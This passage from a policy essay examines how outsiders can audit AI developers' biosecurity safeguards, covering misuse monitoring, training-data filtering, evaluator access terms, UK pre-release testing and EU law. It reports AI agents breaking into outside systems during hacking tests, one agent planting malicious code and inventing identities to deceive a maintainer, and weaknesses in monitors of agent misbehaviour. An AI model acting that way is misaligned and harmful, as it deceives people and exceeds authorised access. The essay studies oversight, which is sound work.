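Random sampling is therefore useful for finding gaps in coverage but not for finding rare misuse. If 1 per cent of a developer's traffic bypassed the filter, a sample of 300 conversations would probably reveal it, as long as the auditor drew the sample from a list that included unfiltered conversations. But a hostile user might have one dangerous conversation among millions of harmless ones. Sampling users instead of conversations helps only a little. If five of 50,000 contractors were hostile, an auditor would have to examine about 22,500 contractors for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the five.

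To find rare misuse, the developer has to search every conversation with software. The main question is how much the software misses, which the auditor can measure by planting test conversations. If the auditor plants 200 and the software flags 190, it catches about 95 per cent of conversations like those. Biologists who haven't seen the software's instructions should write the planted conversations, because otherwise the test will mostly contain kinds of misuse that the software's designers had already thought of.

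Efforts to reduce false alarms can make a monitoring system miss many real cases. thezvi describes another of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which looks for misbehaviour by the models themselves. Its second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but on two of the measures it also discarded most of the real cases.

A full search can also miss whole groups of records. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Staff noticed the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

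Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter (2026) that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the original 141,006 runs covered. An auditor should settle those questions before searching, because a finding of three incidents in 141,006 transcripts is reassuring only if the reader knows how many transcripts existed.

### Biological data used in training

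Public descriptions of training data are usually too vague to test. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* adds licensed data, human annotation and data from the company's own products. Neither list names a biological source, so a reader can't tell whether the private datasets include material such as a drug company's unpublished experiments.

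An auditor would want to know which specialised biological collections the company bought or licensed, what it removed as too dangerous, and whether the removal worked. The removal needs a direct check because filters on training data can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. thezvi recounts how Anthropic tried to keep a set of transcripts about deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data, but other websites had copied them without the identifying markers, and the filters were misconfigured for several generations of models. A company could make the same mistakes with a list of dangerous biology papers.

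The auditor could take 500 documents the company says it excluded and search the training files for exact and near copies. The same search should cover the questions the company uses to test its models in biology. Some of Anthropic's evaluations have leaked into its training data, and a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

### Laboratory work

An AI developer may also run biological experiments, or pay others to run them. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

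Both accounts could be true, since a model can help with a discovery that other people had nearly made. To assign credit, an auditor would put the group's notebooks and the conversation logs in date order and see where each idea first appeared. Nothing in the dispute suggests danger, but an auditor could use the same records to establish what matters for safety: who proposed each experiment, who carried it out, in which building, and who approved it. A company that can't reconstruct this history for a discovery it is proud of probably can't do so for experiments it would prefer not to discuss.

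Automated laboratories make these records more important, and often better. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company with robotic laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments to lower the cost of making proteins. Ginkgo's equipment ran more than 36,000 reactions. Because two companies were involved, there should be two sets of records. OpenAI's should show the experiments GPT-5 designed, and Ginkgo's should show what the robots did and which materials they used. An auditor can compare them and ask about any experiment that appears in only one set.

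The legal duty to report such work may depend on the contractor, because the US policy of July 2026 covers privately funded research only at institutions that also receive federal life-science funding. An auditor should therefore ask the developer for a list of every outside laboratory it has paid, and find out which ones receive that funding.

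## Who audits AI developers, and on what terms

An auditor can ask a developer for its laboratory invoices, exemption lists and logs, but in most places the developer is free to refuse, so access has to be negotiated, as it was at Biopreparat. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives the most detailed public terms. Anthropic shows chosen outsiders safety evidence that it won't publish, and they publish their conclusions.

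### Anthropic's three tiers

The company sorts these outsiders into three tiers. A Reuters report carried by NDTV and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* give the terms:

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator sees | Whatever Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | More information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see |
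| Who approves publication | Anthropic | Nobody | Nobody |
| What Anthropic may redact | Anything, in effect, since it approves the text | Narrow categories fixed in advance | The same |
| Can the evaluator object in public? | Only with approval | Yes, without revealing what was cut | Yes, on the same condition |
| Known members | SecureBio | None named | METR |

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has six employees working inside Anthropic with company laptops and desks. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but will generally try to share it when a question requires it.

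Withholding customer data matters more for biology than for most of METR's work. METR mainly studies whether AI systems might act against the people who run them, and much of the evidence for that is in a company's own test runs. Evidence that somebody is using Claude to plan work on a virus is in the customer's conversations. Unless Anthropic made an exception, METR's team could not compare the chikungunya case in the September threat report with the original messages. The team could probably still check whether the biology filter had scanned all the traffic, because that requires only counts of conversations.

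METR, the evaluator with the most access, lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report among its publications, one on misaligned models (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). The chapter on chemical and biological weapons went instead to SecureBio, which is in the lowest access tier.

### SecureBio and the biology chapter

SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit, and few organisations are better qualified to read Anthropic's chapter. Its AI team tripled in size during 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). The team concentrates on testing whether a model expands what someone could do, which is harder than testing whether it knows biology.

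SecureBio first published a pilot review of the previous risk report, apparently the one from February 2026. That report has separate chapters for known and novel weapons, and the chapter on novel weapons is only about seven pages long. A reviewer has to test its claims about what the models can do and what the safeguards prevent, and whether the overall risk rating follows from them. SecureBio said that to reach public conclusions, an outside assessor would need at least all the non-public data behind the company's determination and answers to follow-up questions.

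That is a sensible minimum for judging whether a conclusion follows from its evidence, but it would not be enough for a full audit. A reviewer who received every document behind the February rating would probably have found nothing about the unfiltered contractor traffic, because Anthropic had not yet considered it. The reviewer would have needed to ask for something outside the chapter, such as a total from the billing system, to discover the gap. An evaluator in the first tier can ask for that too, but Anthropic sets the scope of the investigation.

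In mid-October, SecureBio was still reviewing the chapter from the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is finished. It gives newer partners less of both at first, to check that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills, which is reasonable. But this means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will then decide whether to give it better terms. Anthropic could reduce the pressure on SecureBio by publishing its criteria for that decision before it reads the review.

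The approval rule also means that readers of a favourable first-tier review can't tell whether Anthropic declined to approve an unfavourable one. The two organisations could deal with this by announcing a publication date when the work starts, so that readers could at least ask why if no review appeared by then.

*SecureBio*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's testing, lists several automated tests that the organisation SecureBio helped to develop for Claude Mythos Preview, including long virology tasks and a multiple-choice virology exam. SecureBio's biologists know the weaknesses of those tests better than anybody, but they may also be inclined to judge them favourably because they helped to develop them. A second group of biologists should review that part of the chapter.

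### What access adds

MCNAIR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence and agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls below the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR also found some real weaknesses, which shows that a careful reader can do a good deal with a system card.

One weakness is that the model might have done better with a larger allowance of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in a test where models and people design RNA sequences. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two or three hours on the test, and gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens. A million tokens cost about $50, while MCNAIR put an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour. MCNAIR estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources, though its own prices imply a ratio of 6 to 15.

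MCNAIR could only recommend that Anthropic run the test with more tokens or justify the token limit. An auditor with access to the model could run the test with one million, ten million and a hundred million tokens and see whether the score kept rising. If it did, the published result would understate what a well-funded group could get from the model.

The expert studies are even harder to check from outside. MCNAIR suggested that they might have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. One expert's unusual view could therefore change the result a lot, but the public sees only the company's summary. An auditor could ask the most worried expert what the summary left out.

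Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found the same difficulty across the industry in 2025. Outsiders could clearly interpret the results of only one kind of published biorisk evaluation, automatically graded question sets, because they could usually look at sample questions. These sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's published biorisk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The more realistic tests came with too little information to show what a given score meant. Developers should move to better tests, but public reports may become harder to check as they do.

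METR's review of a different part of the February report is a good example of what a reviewer can do with non-public evidence. The section argued about the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic supplied:

- a version of the report containing five passages that the public version redacts
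- a draft of the company's own internal review
- answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the text

METR (2026) originally found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and published both reviews with an explanation of the differences. A public reader could perhaps have found the same gap in the argument, but would not have known whether one of the five missing passages addressed it.

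The internal review may have been the most valuable of the three documents, because employees who criticise a draft know where the evidence is weak. METR also interviewed key employees in its first review, of a pilot report in 2025. Any auditor of a biology chapter should ask for both the internal review and interviews with key employees.

METR was examining an argument that Anthropic had written. A reviewer in that position tends to spend most of the time on risks the company has thought of. An auditor who starts from the company's traffic, staff and purchases can find risks missing from the report, although this takes much longer.

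### What OpenAI and Google have arranged

OpenAI has promised an arrangement similar to Anthropic's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The best-documented access it has given so far is narrower. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. That system does not look for customers seeking help with a pathogen.

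Early in 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise that again examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. They let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their secrets appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control over it. These terms were already better for the evaluator than those of Anthropic's current first tier.

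Both companies also publish biology tests by outsiders. For example, SecureBio tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Such tests can show how a model responds to a biologist's questions, but not whether the company's filters were running on a particular date in the past. Neither company has described a biology audit that covers its logs and exemptions. Google does not appear to have announced embedded evaluators.

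The field has changed quickly. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had only piloted some informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and did not yet have formal arrangements for access.

### Two scales for comparing audits

Companies use "audit" for anything from a week of questions to a permanent office, so researchers have proposed ways to grade the work. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the better external testing that developers already commission. The second and third require more time and access than the first and rely less on the company's word. The fourth is continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and would be strong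 enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Jacob Charnock and colleagues grade the access that external evaluators get. They treat access to the model, information about it and the time allowed separately, because an evaluator might have plenty of one and little of another. At the lowest level, "black-box" access, the evaluator can send questions and read answers, and has minimal information. At the middle level, "grey-box" access, the evaluator can also see or control some of the model's workings, and has substantial information. At the highest level, "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine the model's internals and has comprehensive information.

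Current work fits these scales only roughly:

| Work | Access | Assurance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNAIR on Mythos 5.1 | Below the lowest level | Below level 1 | It used no non-public evidence |
| SecureBio on the August biology chapter | Some non-public information; access to the model unclear | Level 1 at most | Anthropic sets the scope and approves publication |
| METR's embedded team | High for information, lower for the model | Between levels 1 and 2 | The work continues and covers much of the company, but the architecture and customer data are off limits |

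Biology therefore has no audit above the first level, although METR's team shows that Anthropic can offer more. Moving SecureBio up a level would help, because SecureBio could then publish without permission. Adding two or three biologists to the embedded team would be even better, because they could follow a question from the risk report to the filter logs without negotiating each step.

Neither scale measures whether the auditor chose the right thing to examine, which was the problem at Dugway. A team with white-box access could spend a year studying the model's internals without ever checking whether the filter was on.

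### The model that Britain did not test

Developers can also withdraw access they used to give. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had worked closely with Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers its models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data on its classifiers. It said the researchers had tried to get around its safeguards, and that it had used their findings to improve them.

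A year later, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times and are cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). They said the decision had caused concern at AISI and in Whitehall. The Cabinet Office's reply, that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", doesn't deny the report. Ticong quotes no explanation from Anthropic and notes that neither side has said whether AISI will get the model later.

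None of the several possible explanations is fully convincing. Only selected American organisations can use Mythos 5.1, but the same was true of Mythos 5, which AISI did test. Anthropic might have run out of time, but MCNAIR notes that the company gave a near-final version to other outsiders who assessed different risks, such as the model acting on its own.

In a recent accident, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs while testing cyber capabilities with internet access on and some safeguards off. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. Ticong reports that Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

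This would justify holding back a cyber test, but it is a weaker reason to hold back a biology one. Biologists can learn a lot from a model with no internet connection, and Anthropic could have offered AISI the biology test alone. MCNAIR found no sign that Anthropic had asked any outsider to assess the model's chemical and biological capabilities before release, so without AISI, that part of the finding may have had no independent check.

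The refusal proves little about the model. AISI works with companies by agreement, so Anthropic broke no rule. But Anthropic had agreed to tests of its previous model, which makes this refusal more informative. Anthropic should give its reason, even a short one such as "we have paused all tests by foreign governments". Otherwise people will guess at the reason, and some will suspect that it was hiding something.

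### What the law can compel

The European Union has the strongest legal power, which in laboratory terms is closer to an inspection than an audit. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

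These powers cover biological risks. The most capable models are classed as posing "systemic risk", and the EU's code of practice for them lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that developers must assess. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, which also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

The Act applies to models on the EU market, so a model offered only in the United States, such as Mythos 5.1, is a harder case. However, Mythos shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, so if Anthropic sells Fable in Europe, the Commission could probably examine most of what matters. It is less clear whether the Commission could also examine Mythos with its biology safeguards relaxed.

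American rules are weaker or further off:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and requires large developers to say how far they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to use any. Its protection for employees who report dangers may do more for an auditor than the disclosure rule.
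- Illinois will not require audits until 2028.
- The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by commissioning a cybersecurity review and never show anybody its biology logs.

Anthropic has proposed its own legal framework, which lists biological weapons first among four priority risks. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose its directors, can already demand an outside audit of the risk reports without waiting for legislation. The Next Web reported that the trust had not used this power by mid-August. The contractor episode would have been a good occasion to use it.

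### Can a developer choose its own auditor?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who say METR is not really independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. METR's reply is about money. Its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it free access to models and tokens. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it presumably doesn't need developers' fees.

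That answers the objection about financial dependence better than the one about shared outlook, because people with similar training may overlook the same things, whoever pays them. Only the reviews themselves can answer the second objection, and METR did find against Anthropic on the February report. But one critical finding can't show how METR would behave if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement.

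Financial dependence is a bigger concern with Accenture, the consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture directly for the first phase. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A firm that has spent that much on a new line of business will want to keep its first big customer. Anthropic admits there is no settled system for funding evaluators, and thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

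The company compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison fails on the point in dispute because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. The chemical weapons treaty offers a workable compromise. It lets a state object to inspectors, but only before the state receives notice of an inspection. Similarly, a public body could keep a list of qualified biology auditors, let each developer reject a few, and then assign one of the rest.

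### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and compares it to two auditors in a large organisation who find real problems in the few areas they reach. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

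In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This supports Strand, since nobody would have found them without access, but also Krell, since there are probably more if one person can find several in three weeks.

Auditors can estimate how many faults they have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose the first team finds eight faults in a biology filter and the second finds six, including three that the first team also found. The second team caught three of the first team's eight, so it seems to catch about three faults in eight. If its six faults are three-eighths of the total, the filter would have about 16, of which the two teams have found 11. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. Even so, readers would learn more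 from an estimate of five undiscovered faults than from a statement that the auditors had limited time.

### Redactions and leaks

Redactions are less worrying when an outsider has read the redacted text. METR read the five redacted passages in the February report and could say whether they changed its view. Readers of the August report have had less help assessing a redacted incident. The Next Web lists details of that incident among the things that would settle its doubts about the company.

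Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR called for prompt publication, openness about redactions, and private staff interviews, which chemical weapons inspectors do not get.

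The right to object publicly to a redaction is a good but limited safeguard. If METR says a cut was excessive and Anthropic says it was necessary, readers cannot tell who is right. A third person with clearance could read the passage and rule on it. In biology, some cuts will be right. In those cases, the evaluator could apply managed access to the document by giving the category and length of the cut and saying whether the conclusion depends on the hidden passage.

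Wide access also creates more ways for confidential information to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". The embedded team works under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

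These precautions seem adequate for most company records. Dangerous biological answers need stricter handling because a leak could help somebody make a weapon, not just cost the company money. Evaluators can read such transcripts on the developer's machines and take away only counts and grades. Keeping evaluators out altogether would do little for security at a company that had given so many contractors unfiltered access. An evaluator might have asked why the filter's log was empty, and six more people whose names and employer the company knows add very little to the risk.
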